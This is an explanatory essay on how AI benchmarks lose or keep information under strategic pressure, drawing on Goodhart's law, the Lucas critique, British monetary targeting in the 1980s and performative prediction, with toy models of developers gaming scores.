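# The Lucas critique, Goodhart's law and performative prediction as models of AI benchmarks: equilibrium or decay

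## How a published measure can change what it measures

A measure is a published number or rule that people use to judge something. Examples include exam marks, credit scores, traffic forecasts and rankings. People who know of a measure and stand to gain or lose by it may change their behavior. This can change the thing that the measure's readers care about, or only the link between that thing and the measure. Three bodies of work deal with this effect. The Lucas critique, from economics, is the argument that a statistical relation which held under one policy may fail under another because people adapt to the policy. Goodhart's law, in the wording made famous by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, is that a measure ceases to be a good one when it becomes a target. Performative prediction, a field of machine learning that began in 2020, is the study of predictive models whose use changes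 the data they predict. All three bear on AI benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare their models and compete. They may not agree on whether a measure under this pressure settles into a steady state, swings back and forth, or keeps losing information.

A measure can have such effects even when nobody cheats. If navigation software shows the same fast road to everyone leaving a concert, the drivers fill the road and it is no longer fast. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) use this case to separate the general effect from deliberate manipulation, since the drivers only followed advice. Their survey also includes examples that work differently. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge the borrower more interest, which makes default more likely. A family that learns that a model predicts school success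 partly from the number of books at home can buy more books. Some US school districts predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate so that they can spend money on those pupils and prove the prediction wrong.

Here, a measure's object is what readers want to learn from it, and a response is the change in behaviour that follows from publishing or rewarding it.

### Benchmarks and the people who act on them

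The word "benchmark" comes from land surveying, where it meant a physical mark from which surveyors measured heights (*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, 2025). Measuring a hill does not change its height, but AI developers read leaderboards and can change their models in response.

Deborah Raji and colleagues defined an AI benchmark in 2021 as one or more datasets, together with a metric, that a community of researchers has adopted as a common way to compare methods. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues use the same definition in *More than Marketing?* (2024). The dataset holds questions or tasks with "ground truth" labels, which mark the answers that count as right. The metric turns a model's answers into a score, and a leaderboard ranks models by score. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) notes that evaluators usually run a model on many benchmarks to cover its different abilities. A newer kind of leaderboard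 has no fixed answers. On Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), people compare the outputs of two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer, and a statistical procedure turns the votes into a ranking.

Readers of a leaderboard mostly want to know how capable a model is, not how it did on these particular questions. Nobody can observe that capability directly, so *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) represents it as a latent quality, a number that the paper assumes developers know and the benchmark's designer does not.

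Many people act on benchmark scores, including users choosing between models, organisations buying them, investors choosing between laboratories, and researchers looking for techniques worth pursuing (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*). How much they rely on the scores varies. In September 2024, Hardy and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States who worked in research, product and policy. All of them used benchmarks to compare models. In research, a better score could be enough by itself. One team lead said that a paper that does not beat the benchmark will not get published. In product and policy work, people mostly wanted more evidence before making a decision, and one software developer had never seen anyone launch a product, or hold one back, because of a benchmark. A poor result was more likely to rule a model out than a good result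 was to rule one in. The sample was too small to show how common these practices are, some participants were recommended by others, and models and benchmarks have both changed a good deal since 2024. Still, because a poor score can rule a model out, developers have a reason to prepare for a benchmark even if a good score decides little.

Regulators have started to rely on benchmarks too. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model can count as a systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which evaluators establish with technical tools that include benchmarks. Recital 111 adds that these benchmarks should be strong predictors of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* includes a proposal to statistically condense scores from a diverse set of existing benchmarks into a simpler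 measure of capability, and to use that measure to identify high-impact models. Because the classification brings extra duties, a developer may prefer a low score to a high one. A benchmark that predicts capability well today might therefore predict it less well once a legal duty depends on the result.

More often developers want to score high, and they can make money by doing so. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) cites evidence that leaderboard rank correlates with commercial adoption, though the same correlation would appear if buyers ignored leaderboards and picked better models. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) repeats reports that companies have spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to reach top scores on tests such as the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI. Chen and colleagues build the incentive into their model by making the reward depend on rank. A higher rank never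 earns less than a lower one, and in the extreme case first place takes the whole reward. Because one developer can rise only if another falls, a developer who ignores the leaderboard can lose places even if its AI model gets no worse.

### Response, overfitting and test error

Developers may respond to a published measure by improving the capability it measures, as when a developer whose model trails in coding invests in making it code better. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) model developers who divide their investment between capabilities such as mathematics, coding and science. They assume that investment produces real capability and that a developer gains by winning comparisons against its rivals. In data from Arena and from OpenRouter, a service that records which models people use, they find that developers improve more in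 the categories where they lag. This is consistent with real investment, but also with developers learning what voters like in those categories. Arena votes alone cannot confirm the model's assumption that investment yields capability.

Gaming is a response to a measure that raises the score by more than it improves the thing being measured. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* uses "benchmark gaming" more broadly, for any strategic action that improves a model's leaderboard position. The crudest form is training a model on the test questions. Chen and colleagues are more concerned with training on the test task, in which the developer does not use the test questions but prepares the model for that kind of problem, for instance with practice data in the benchmark's format. Benchmark rules often do not forbid this, and outsiders find it hard to detect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documents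 another form, in which Chatbot Arena let a small group of providers test many variants of a model privately and release only the best performer.

Statistical overfitting is a different problem. A model overfits when it learns accidental patterns in one sample of data and so does worse on new data from the same source. This can happen without an audience. Someone working alone who repeatedly tunes a program against the same thousand examples will probably overfit to them. A whole field that keeps reusing one test set runs the same risk, and Chen and colleagues note that such reuse can erode the statistical guarantees behind a test. They add that comparisons on fixed data held up fairly well in practice, with rankings on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, carrying over to other image datasets.

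Finally, test error is the chance variation in a score that comes from which questions happen to be on the test. If a model would answer 80% of all questions of some kind correctly, its score on a test of 200 such questions has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or about 2.8 percentage points, so two equally good models will often score several points apart. NIST, the US standards institute, has published statistical methods for estimating this uncertainty and tried them on 22 large language models and three benchmarks.

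One way to tell these apart is to write new questions of the same kind. Random error may raise or lower the new score, but it shrinks as more questions are added. The score should drop if it rested on overfitting or if the model had seen the test items. But a model whose developer trained it for the test task will keep most of its advantage, because it practised on the same kind of question. Its weakness appears only on other tasks that the same ability should help with. A larger test of the same kind therefore doesn't fix this form of gaming and may not reveal it.

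Writers on AI evaluation often use "overfitting" loosely. In *Reality Check* (2025), it covers any optimisation of models for test performance at the expense of real-world robustness, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* applies it to providers who adapt to one leaderboard. Both uses describe responses to a measure. The economists Frankel and Kartik are stricter. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), they call their argument about gaming "orthogonal" to concerns about overfitting.

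The distinction blurs in one case, because developers can exploit test error. When Hays and colleagues wrote, the top model on Arena won only 58% of its contests against the model in 20th place. With margins that small and a limited number of votes, chance affects the rankings. Hays and colleagues cite an experiment in which identical copies of one model landed several places apart. A developer who submits the same model twice therefore gets two scores and can advertise the better one. Submitting twice is a response to test error, and it would give no advantage if votes were unlimited.

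### Shifting, settling and staying informative

Asking whether people's response ruins a measure combines three questions. Does the relation between the measure and its object change once people respond? Does it eventually stop changing? If so, does the measure still carry information about its object? A relation that has changed may settle or keep changing, and even if it settles, the measure may no longer be useful to the people who read it.

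An equilibrium is a state in which nobody has a reason to change the measure or their response to it, so both stay as they are. Chen and colleagues study equilibria to find out "whether incentives can ever settle" or whether a leaderboard produces a lasting arms race. In a cycle, developers game the score, readers discount it, developers lose the incentive to game it, readers come to trust it again, and the gaming resumes. The information in the measure rises and falls without a trend. In decay, the measure loses information about its object with each round of publication and response.

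With only a short record, it is hard to tell decay from a slow approach to equilibrium. If a benchmark's correlation with ability has fallen from 0.9 to 0.8 to 0.75, the correlation might keep falling to zero or level off at 0.7. Extrapolating from those three values requires a theory of why developers respond to the benchmark as they do.

A measure can reach an equilibrium and still be uninformative. In *Learning from Manipulable Signals*, Ekmekci, Gorno and colleagues (2020) study a principal, such as an investor, who watches a noisy performance measure and decides when to walk away from an agent whose type is hidden. The agent can, with effort, secretly inflate the measure. The game has exactly one Markov equilibrium (an equilibrium in which behaviour depends only on the current state), but as both players become extremely patient, the principal learns nothing useful from the measure.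 An equilibrium can also preserve all the information. Frankel and Kartik describe a standard case from the economics of signalling in which better candidates find it easier to raise the signal. Candidates distort their behaviour, which shifts the relation between signal and type, but the observer can still work out everyone's type exactly.

### A small example

The following example is an illustration with invented numbers, and not a finding about any real benchmark. It simplifies Frankel and Kartik's model.

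Each developer has one AI model of quality q, and q varies between developers with variance 1. The published score is

x = q + g,

where g is gaming, which adds to the score and nothing to the quality. (Real investment of the kind that Raman and colleagues have in mind is left out on purpose.) Readers put weight w on the score. At w = 0 they ignore it; at w = 1 they treat every extra point as a full point of quality. An extra point therefore earns the developer a reward of w. Gaming by the amount g costs g²/(2a), where a is a positive number for how easily this developer can game. Because g enters as a square, each further point of inflation costs more than the last. The ease of gaming, a, has variance v and is independent of q, so good developers are neither better nor worse at it than bad ones.

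The developer chooses g to make reward minus cost as large as possible:

w(q + g) − g²/(2a).

A little more gaming brings in w per point and costs g/a per point (the derivative of the cost). The developer stops where the two are equal, w = g/a, which gives

g = w·a.

Quality has dropped out. Two developers with the same a inflate their scores by the same amount, however good their models are.

The score is now x = q + w·a. Its variance is 1 + w²v, its covariance with quality is 1, and the share of the variance in quality that it explains (the R² of a regression of q on x) is

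1 / (1 + w²v).

With no reward (w = 0), nobody games the score, so the score x equals quality q and explains all the variance in quality. With w = 1 and v = 1, the score explains half of that variance.

An example with two developers shows how the half is lost. The first has q = 1 and a = 0.5, and the second has q = 0.5 and a = 1.5. When readers ignore the score (w = 0), the developers score 1 and 0.5, which ranks them correctly. At w = 1 they score 1.5 and 2, so the weaker model ranks first.

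A weight of 1 is a reasonable choice for readers, because it is what anyone would estimate from scores that nobody yet had a reason to inflate. Frankel and Kartik call it the naive policy. Readers may later refit the weight to the new scores, and developers will then respond to the new weight, but the loss is already there after the first step. It arises because some developers can game more easily than others. If a were the same for all of them, v would be 0, every score would rise by the same amount, and readers who knew that amount could subtract it and recover every developer's quality exactly.

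## The view that a measure used for control loses its meaning

In the example above, rewarding the score removed half of its information in one step. Many writers expect the loss to continue until the measure is worthless, usually citing Goodhart's law, Campbell's law or a sentence by Strathern. The original texts make narrower claims, which differ from one another.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

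In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, spoke at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney. Central banks had recently begun to set targets for the growth of the money supply to control inflation, because money had moved closely with total spending. Economists define money in several ways, some broader than others, and call each one an aggregate. Each country picked the aggregate that had tracked spending most steadily. By 1975 many of these relations between money and spending had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst in the aggregates that central banks had picked. Goodhart remarked that any regularity found in statistics "will tend to collapse" when someone puts pressure on it in order to control something.

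In a later account, reprinted in the blog post *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart says he meant the remark as a "humorous, throwaway line", based on some limited observation but no deeper analysis. (He and Christopher Hennessy published a formal model in 2023.) He also points out that both the people under control and the authorities respond. Authorities that have set a target want to show that they met it, so they may change their own behaviour or overlook manipulation by others.

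In a 1970s paper on evaluating social programmes, the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more people use a quantitative indicator, such as crime figures or school test scores, for social decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures". The indicator will then also distort the process that people use it to monitor. *Goodhart's law or duck shoving* (Young, 2025) gives an anecdote that illustrates both effects. A surgical department has to operate within six months. When the six months are up, it sends patients back to the specialist for reassessment, which resets their recorded waiting time. The waiting-time figure becomes misleading, and the patients, who still need their operations, have to attend an extra appointment.

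Campbell's "the more" refers to how heavily people use the indicator, not to the passage of time. In the last section's example, the score explains a share 1/(1 + w²v) of the variance in quality, where w is the weight that readers put on the score and v is the variance in how easily developers can game the benchmark. With v = 1, the share is 80% at w = 0.5, 50% at w = 1 and 20% at w = 2. The score therefore explains less as readers rely on it more, as Campbell held. But if readers keep w at 1, the share stays at 50% indefinitely, so his law can be true of a measure that has stopped getting worse.

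The best-known wording comes from Strathern (1997), in *'Improving ratings'*, an article about the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She took the idea from the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin, who had written that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure" and had connected this with Goodhart (Hoskin 1996).

Strathern's example is the 2.1, the upper second-class degree. She argues that the more people expect every student to get one, the less well it distinguishes between individual students. If, for example, half of the students get at least a 2.1, then in half of all possible pairs one student has reached the grade and the other has not. If nine in ten get it, this is true of only 18% of pairs (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). This can happen without any cheating, because students have learned more and most of them are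 now above the grade's fixed threshold.

Hoskin's argument behind the example starts from David Hume's point that we cannot infer what people ought to do from what they do. Using a measure as a target ignores this gap, because the measure then both describes performance and prescribes it. Strathern traces the practice to a 1792 proposal to give numerical marks in examinations. Audits nominally test how well academics perform, but in a later article, *The Tyranny of Transparency*, Strathern (2000) claims that everyone knows they really test how amenable academics are to being audited. If she is right, an audit score still carries information, but not about what it was meant to measure.

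Goodhart's remark is about a relation between two quantities, which can fail even if statisticians count both correctly. Campbell worried about corruption of both the figures and the work behind them. Strathern and Hoskin were interested in what happens to a description when people start treating it as an instruction.

### The British money targets

Goodhart counts Britain among the countries that adopted monetary targets in the early 1970s, but Robin Leigh-Pemberton, the Governor of the Bank of England, dated British targeting to 1976, a year after the Sydney conference. If Leigh-Pemberton is right, the British record of the following decade tests Goodhart's law on events that Goodhart had not seen when he stated it.

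In October 1986, the Governor reviewed that record in a lecture at Loughborough University, printed in the Bank of England's *Financial change and broad money*. The main target was for £M3, a broad measure of money consisting largely of the sterling deposits that the domestic private sector held in British banks. The authorities chose it because they believed its growth had a reasonably predictable relation to the growth of nominal income (national income in current prices).

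Economists describe this relation by the velocity of money, which is nominal income in a year divided by the stock of money. In growth rates, approximately,

growth of money = growth of nominal income − growth of velocity.

Suppose a government wants nominal income to grow by 8% a year. It needs money growth of 8% if velocity is constant, but about 12% if velocity is falling by 4% a year. If it holds money growth to 8% while velocity is falling at that rate, income will grow by only about 4%. Choosing the right target therefore requires an accurate forecast of velocity.

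From the end of the war until 1979, the velocity of broad money rose fairly consistently, except in 1971–73. From 1980 it fell by an average of 4% a year, a rate that compounds to about 22% over six years.

According to the Bank of England lecture, the government ended exchange controls in late 1979. This soon made the "corset", its direct control on the banks, ineffective, and it removed the corset the following year. The banks moved into mortgage lending, which building societies had until then rationed to some extent, and household debt rose from around 40% of annual household income to almost 70%. To fund the extra lending, banks and building societies competed for deposits by offering better terms. The share of deposits at the large London banks held in seven-day accounts or accounts that paid no interest fell from 71% in 1980 to 41% in 1985. Bank deposits had become a more attractive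 way to save, so the stock of deposits could be larger for a given amount of spending.

The fall in £M3's velocity came mainly, and in almost equal parts, from industrial and commercial companies and from financial institutions other than banks. Households were not the main source, because their bank deposits had grown no faster than their incomes. "Round tripping", in which a company borrows from a bank and deposits the money again at a higher rate, may have contributed. It raises both lending and £M3, even if the company spends nothing. Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, includes a reply to a 1985 House of Lords question about how much this and other factors had added to £M3. The reply gave a total increase of £9.8 billion for April to September, with bank lending to the private sector contributing £9.7 billion.

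The authorities met only two of the six annual targets for £M3 before the lecture, and they met the one for 1982–83 only after raising the target range, which fits well with Goodhart's point about authorities that want to claim a success. The range for 1985–86 was 5 to 9%, according to Hansard's *Monetary policy*. The authorities gave up on it during 1985, and the Bank of England's *Problems of monetary policy and change in the City* explains that they "felt justified in overriding the present £M3 target". That December, *Monetary Policy in the 1986 MTFS*, by the senior Treasury official Middleton (1985), listed the decisions needed for the coming year, beginning with what target, "if any", to have for broad money.

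The government set one more target range for broad money. By October 1986 broad money was growing by 18% a year, and a questioner in Hansard (1986) wanted the government to bring that rate closer to the new range. In his Budget speech of March 1987, the Chancellor, Nigel Lawson, cited the Loughborough lecture and dropped the target for broad money (Hansard, 1987). He kept a target range of 2 to 6% for M0, a narrow measure made up mostly of notes and coins.

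The policy had not obviously failed, even though the measure had stopped working. M0, which had also been a target, was still within its range in October 1986, according to the Bank of England's *Developments in monetary policy and in the City's markets*. Inflation, which the targets were meant to reduce, had fallen from a peak of over 20% to about 3%, though the Governor attributed part of the recent decline to cheap imported commodities.

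### Other explanations for the breakdown

Most of the causes the Governor gives in his lecture for the fall in velocity have little to do with the government's use of £M3 as a target. He mentions the end of the controls, new competition between lenders, a recession, the international debt crisis of 1982, and a tax change that led companies to bring investment forward. Banks wanted profitable loans and the deposits to fund them, and they gained nothing from a higher or lower £M3 as such. AI benchmarks differ in an important way, because a developer who raises the score is rewarded for it.

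Taylor, in *Financial Innovation, Inflation and the Stability of the Demand for Broad Money*, found evidence that the relation had not broken down. He estimated an equation for the demand for £M3 between 1964 and 1985 that included the interest rate on the new high-interest chequing accounts. He found no sign of a break from the banking reforms of 1971, and the equation forecast well for the 20 quarters from 1981 to 1985. On this evidence, the old relation was incomplete, and economists could fix it by adding a variable. But the fix came too late for policymakers, who could not have planned around an interest rate on accounts that banks did not yet offer.

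Some commentators saw no reason for the authorities to drop the target. An article in The Spectator (1987) argued that control of broad money had passed the only test that mattered, because inflation fell, and that officials should have left the system alone.

A comparison across countries provides better evidence for Goodhart's explanation. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics* reports a 1985 study by Andersen of several aggregates in a range of developed economies. In each country, the aggregate that policy targeted had a different relation to the economy from the others. General upheaval in finance alone would be unlikely to make the targeted aggregate stand out in every country.

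The way central banks chose their targets weakens even this comparison. By Goodhart's account, each bank picked the aggregate whose relation to income had looked most stable so far. The steadiest of several relations over a limited period was probably partly lucky, so its later performance will tend to disappoint even if nobody responds to the choice. This selection effect is related to the overfitting described in the previous section, and it could produce the pattern that Goodhart noticed. The British record probably reflects some selection, a good deal of deregulation and some response to control, and the velocity figures alone cannot separate them.

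### What endless decay would require

As a set of premises, the argument that these texts support looks like this:

1. Before anyone uses the measure for control, it carries information about its object.
2. Once someone uses it for control, people gain or lose by it.
3. People can move the measure without moving the object by as much, and some can do this more easily than others.
4. Therefore the relation between the measure and its object shifts, and the measure carries less information than before.

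This is a strong argument, and the surgical department shows that gaming a measure takes little ingenuity. According to *What's measured is what matters*, a study of targets in the English health service in the 2000s, a government that ignores the argument has to assume that the part it measures can stand for the whole and that gaming does not matter.

But the conclusion only compares the periods before and after control begins. Decay continues indefinitely only if something keeps growing. Suppose, in the example from the last section, that readers keep w at 1 while the variance in ease of gaming grows by half every year, from 1 to 1.5 to 2.25. The share of the variance in quality that the score explains then falls from 50% to 40%, 31% and 23%, and heads towards zero. If the variance levels off at 2 instead, the share stops falling at 33%. A reward that kept rising would have the same effect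 as gaming that kept getting easier for some developers. So would real improvement on a test with a maximum score, as with the 2.1, because more and more candidates would reach the maximum.

Endless decay also requires that nobody revise the measure. This condition is not sufficient, since the loss of meaning stays constant if the measure and the pressure on it do. But if the measure can be revised, growing skill at gaming does not have to make measurement useless. The people in charge can switch to a measure that nobody has yet learned to game, if they can find an informative one.

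Goodhart's remark supplies neither of these further premises, and the British authorities did revise their measures. They redefined aggregates, moved the ranges and in the end relied on M0. Campbell's law implies a growing loss only if people rely on the indicator more heavily each year. Strathern comes closest, because the audits she describes demand "improvement", which has no stopping point, and she writes of the "runaway character" of assessment. Demands that rise every year would have the same effect as a rising w. But her article interprets a culture and does not measure how informative university ratings were from one year to the next. Hoskin calls Goodhart's law an "inevitable corollary" of accountability, but an inevitable loss can still have a limit.

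### The claim about AI benchmarks

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) apply Goodhart's law to AI. They write that a benchmark is valid only while scores on it correlate with the capability that it is meant to test, and argue that optimising for the benchmark undermines this correlation. They argue more broadly that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible, so they need a reason to discount rising scores.

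People who hold this view cite as their main example SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems on which the top systems scored near 80%. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting results on it. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed to solve and found material flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that models from several developers could reproduce some reference solutions without looking them up.

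These findings are serious, but only some of them fit Goodhart's law. A test that rejects correct answers is a mistake by the people who wrote it, and the mistake would exist even if nobody cared about the score. Models that reproduce the solutions may have learned them because a developer wanted a higher score, or because the problems were public and ended up in training data collected from the web. As with £M3, only one of several causes is a response to the measure. Landgrebe and Smith also compare scores above 70% on SWE-bench Verified with roughly 23% on SWE-bench Pro at its release. They grant that the newer tasks are longer and harder, which explains part of the gap. A gap between two tests also cannot show whether either is losing information year after year.

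Other writers make weaker claims. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, which reviews about 110 studies from 2014 to 2024, lists "misaligned incentives" and the gaming of results among the flaws of current practice. It also cites scholars who call benchmarks "performative" because these tests influence how developers train and use models. This claim about influence leaves open how much information benchmarks still provide.

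*The Benchmark Trap* describes "an almost cliché temptation to game the established system". One of its examples is Meta's Llama 4. Yann LeCun, the company's former chief AI scientist, said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Another example is FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems that OpenAI paid to have created. OpenAI kept the arrangement quiet until it released its o3 model, and agreed only verbally not to train on the problems. This shows an opportunity to game the benchmark, and the paper concedes that widespread intentional misconduct is hard, if not impossible, to prove.

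The paper also observes that benchmarks remain just as important now that people recognise their limits, partly because there is no better alternative. If so, readers still reward high scores, which preserves the incentive to game the benchmarks. But endless decay requires the measures to stay fixed, and the paper reports that researchers create new benchmarks when models solve the established ones too easily.

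## The Lucas critique: relations that change with the rules

Goodhart had no theory of why a statistical relation should fail once a government relies on it. In 1976 the American economist Robert Lucas supplied one in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*. At the time, economists fitted large statistical models to past data and used them to compare policies that nobody had tried. Most of these models implied that a country could have permanently lower unemployment if it accepted permanently higher inflation. Lucas argued that the models could forecast the next few quarters well and still be worthless for comparing untried policies.

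### The argument in Lucas's notation

In the standard approach, the economy moves from one period to the next according to

y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, θ, ε_t).

Here y_t describes the state of the economy (output, prices, employment), x_t contains policy settings such as tax rates, and ε_t is a random shock. F is the form of the equations, and θ is a list of numbers that economists estimate from past data, such as the share of extra income that households spend. To evaluate a policy, an economist puts the planned values of x into the fitted equations and calculates y. This works only if θ stays the same when the policy changes.

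Lucas saw no reason why it should. The equations in F summarise decisions by households and firms, and these decisions depend on what people expect. A household that receives an extra £1,000 will spend more of it if it expects the same sum every year than if it expects the payment only once. The share it spends, which is part of θ, therefore depends on the government's pattern of payments. Lucas replaced the standard approach with two equations:

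x_t = G(y_t, λ, η_t)

y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, θ(λ), ε_t).

The first equation is the policy rule, with parameters λ and a random disturbance η_t. In the second, θ has become a function of λ. An economist with data from one rule, λ₀, can estimate θ(λ₀), and more data from the same period will make that estimate more precise. But predicting what will happen under another rule, λ₁, requires θ(λ₁). This problem differs from overfitting or test error because it remains even if the economist knows θ(λ₀) exactly.

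The mistake can be large. Lucas used the example of a tax credit for companies that buy equipment. Hall and Jorgenson had estimated the effect of such credits by assuming that companies expect them to be permanent. But governments often use a credit to fight a recession and then withdraw it, so a company has a reason to buy now instead of later. Lucas calculated that introducing a credit that is on for an average of one year and off for an average of five would raise the stock of equipment companies want by about 4.5 times as much as the standard method implied. He noted that the ratio would probably be somewhat smaller if companies took longer than a year to adjust.

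The Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch had made the argument before Lucas, in 1938, and his compatriot Trygve Haavelmo discussed it in 1944. Haavelmo compared an economic relation to the relation between a car's throttle and its top speed on a flat, dry road. A driver can measure that relation precisely and use it to control the car, but it doesn't explain how the car works, and it will fail if someone changes the engine. Lucas wrote that most of his essay was already implicit in work by Milton Friedman, John Muth and Frank Knight.

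### The Phillips curve

The relation that Lucas most wanted to discuss was the Phillips curve, which links inflation to unemployment or output. A simple version is

output gap = 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation),

where the output gap is the percentage by which output exceeds its normal level. Suppose that a central bank has aimed at 2% inflation for many years. Inflation has varied a little around that figure, and everyone expects 2%. The data from these years all lie on the line

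output gap = 0.5 × inflation − 1.

An economist who fits this line without knowing about the role of expectations will conclude that each extra point of inflation raises output by half a point, and that 6% inflation will produce a gap of 2 points (0.5 × 6 − 1). If the central bank moves to 6% without warning, it will get the 2 points at first. Once people expect 6%, the gap is 0.5 × (6 − 6) = 0. Output is then back at its old level, with inflation three times as high.

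How long the gain lasts depends on how fast people learn. If expectations close half the remaining distance each year, they rise from 2% to 4%, 5% and then 5.5%, and the output gap shrinks from 2 points to 1, 0.5 and then 0.25. If people hear about the new policy in advance and believe it, there is no gain.

Lucas derived his version of the curve from the problem that a seller faces. The seller sees the price in its own market rise by more than expected, but cannot tell whether all prices are rising or only its own. It should produce more only in the second case. Let σ² be the variance of unexpected movements in the general price level and τ² the variance of movements in one market relative to the rest. The seller's best guess is that a share τ²/(σ² + τ²) of any surprise belongs to its own market. Averaged over all markets, this gives

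output gap = β × τ²/(σ² + τ²) × (price level − expected price level),

where β measures how readily sellers shift production from one period to another. With β = 1 and equal variances, the coefficient is 0.5, as in the simple version.

In this derivation, unlike the simple version, a change of policy can alter the slope of the line as well as its position. If the new policy also makes inflation more erratic, so that σ² triples, the coefficient falls from 0.5 to 0.25. The share τ²/(σ² + τ²) also measures how informative a seller's price surprises are about its own market, since it is the fraction of their variance that comes from that market. If τ² = 1, it equals 1/(1 + σ²), the same form as the 1/(1 + w²v) in the earlier example of developers who game a benchmark. In both cases, a change in the rules adds noise to a signal that people use, and the signal stays at its new, lower quality until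 the rules change again.

### One shift for each change of rule

Under the 6% policy, inflation again varies a little around its usual level, and the data lie on a new line:

output gap = 0.5 × inflation − 3.

This line has the same slope as the old one, fits as well, and will last as long as the policy does. If the policy has made inflation more erratic, though, each point of inflation goes with a smaller change in output. In either case the relation shifts and then stops shifting, so Lucas's argument predicts a move from one equilibrium to another, not decay.

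A government could prevent the relation from settling, but only by continually raising inflation. To keep output 2 points above normal, it has to keep inflation 4 points above what people expect. If people catch up within a year, it will need inflation of 6%, then 10%, then 14%.

Lucas assumes, without proving it, that people will learn the new rule, and he limits the claim to policies that people understand. If a government changes policy through a series of decisions with no announced pattern, people will find out only gradually, and the movement to a new θ, "if it occurs in a stable way at all", will be impossible to predict. θ will then seem to drift to an economist who keeps refitting the model.

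According to Lucas, forecasters were already dealing with such drift by refitting their equations often, ignoring data from before 1947, and adjusting the constant terms after a run of errors in one direction. Thomas Cooley and Edward Prescott had proposed a model in which θ changes by a random amount each period, θ_{t+1} = θ_t + noise. Such a model can give good forecasts for the next quarter, but uncertainty grows without limit as the forecasts extend further ahead. The drift could just as well strengthen a relation between two quantities as weaken it, though over a few years it could easily look like steady decay.

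For a benchmark, λ would describe how researchers, buyers or regulators use a score, if at all, and how much weight they give it. If a regulator attaches legal duties to the scores, earlier studies of how well they track ability were done under a rule that no longer applies, and they have to be repeated. The new relation between scores and ability should hold if the use of the benchmark then stays the same, but readers may keep changing the weight they put on it as they learn. Lucas held the rule fixed while people adapted to it, whereas research on performative prediction deals with the case in which whoever sets the rule keeps refitting it to people's responses.

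### Deep parameters and their critics

Lucas wanted economists to estimate the function θ(λ) instead of a single θ. This requires a model of the decisions behind the relation, built from features that stay the same when the rules change. Economists call these features deep parameters, and they include people's preferences, the available technology and the costs people face. In the seller's problem, β and τ² are deep parameters. Lucas expected β to be fairly stable over time and saw no reason for τ² to vary systematically with policy. Expected inflation and σ² do depend on policy. Someone who knows β and τ² can work out the Phillips curve under an untried policy.

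The method fails if the deep parameters also change with policy. A common model of prices, for instance, assumes that a fixed share of firms revise their prices each quarter. Firms probably revise them more often when inflation is high. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Juan Rubio-Ramírez (2007) fitted a model of the US economy in which such parameters could drift, and found that the price-setting parameters moved with inflation. A parameter that economists had treated as deep therefore seems to depend on policy.

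Another, logical objection is that the remedy is itself vulnerable to the critique. In *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, Grossman credits Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon with showing this. If a government can change λ, sensible people will know that it might, and their behaviour under the old rule will already reflect this. λ is then one more thing that people try to forecast. Grossman's answer is to model policymakers' choices as well.

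In 1982, the econometrician Christopher Sims argued that truly new policy regimes are rare and that most policy changes are of a kind the public has seen before. People's expectations already allow for such changes, so estimates from past data may still predict the effects of these changes well.

Later tests gave this view some support:

- Sims and Tao Zha (2006) fitted a model to US data in which both the coefficients and the size of the shocks could switch between regimes. The version that fitted best let only the size of the shocks change. When they allowed coefficients to change too, the best version changed only the central bank's own rule, and the differences between regimes were too small to explain the rise and fall of inflation in the 1970s and 1980s.
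- Arturo Estrella and Jeffrey Fuhrer (2003) looked for breaks in several models around known changes in US monetary policy. On Lucas's argument, models that use only past data should break, and models with explicit expectations should hold. They found that some of the models with expectations were less stable than the older type, which also fitted the data better.
- Glenn Rudebusch (2005) simulated economies with forward-looking people and changed the central bank's rule by about as much as it had changed in practice. Simple models fitted to the simulated data hardly shifted. The critique could therefore be correct and still matter little for policy changes of this size.

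Jesper Lindé (2001) simulated an economy in which the critique was quantitatively important and applied a standard test for it. The test could not detect the problem in samples of realistic length, so a failure to find a shift is weak evidence that there was none.

It is unclear how far these results apply to benchmarks. Rudebusch's explanation depends on how much the rule changes, and central banks have mostly made modest changes to their rules. A benchmark that starts as a research tool and later influences sales and investment has probably changed more, but nobody has measured the two kinds of change on a common scale.

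### Prediction rules that allow for manipulation

The same remedy exists in machine learning. In *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) consider a statistician who fits a prediction rule to data from people who had no reason to change their behaviour. The people to whom the rule is later applied know about it and can pay to alter their data.

Suppose the rule adds β, the slope, to a person's prediction for each unit of some feature, and that manipulation has the same cost as gaming did in the earlier example. The person then moves the feature by aβ, where a is the ease of manipulation, and the prediction rises by β × aβ = aβ². With several features, the predictions will be too high by a times the sum of the squared slopes. Ridge regression, a standard technique, penalises this sum, though statisticians usually use it to avoid overfitting. Hennessy and Goodhart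 also derive a justification for the lasso, which penalises the sum of the absolute slopes. The lasso penalty appears in the limit as costs rise ever more steeply with the distance moved, because everyone then moves a feature by roughly the same distance whatever the reward.

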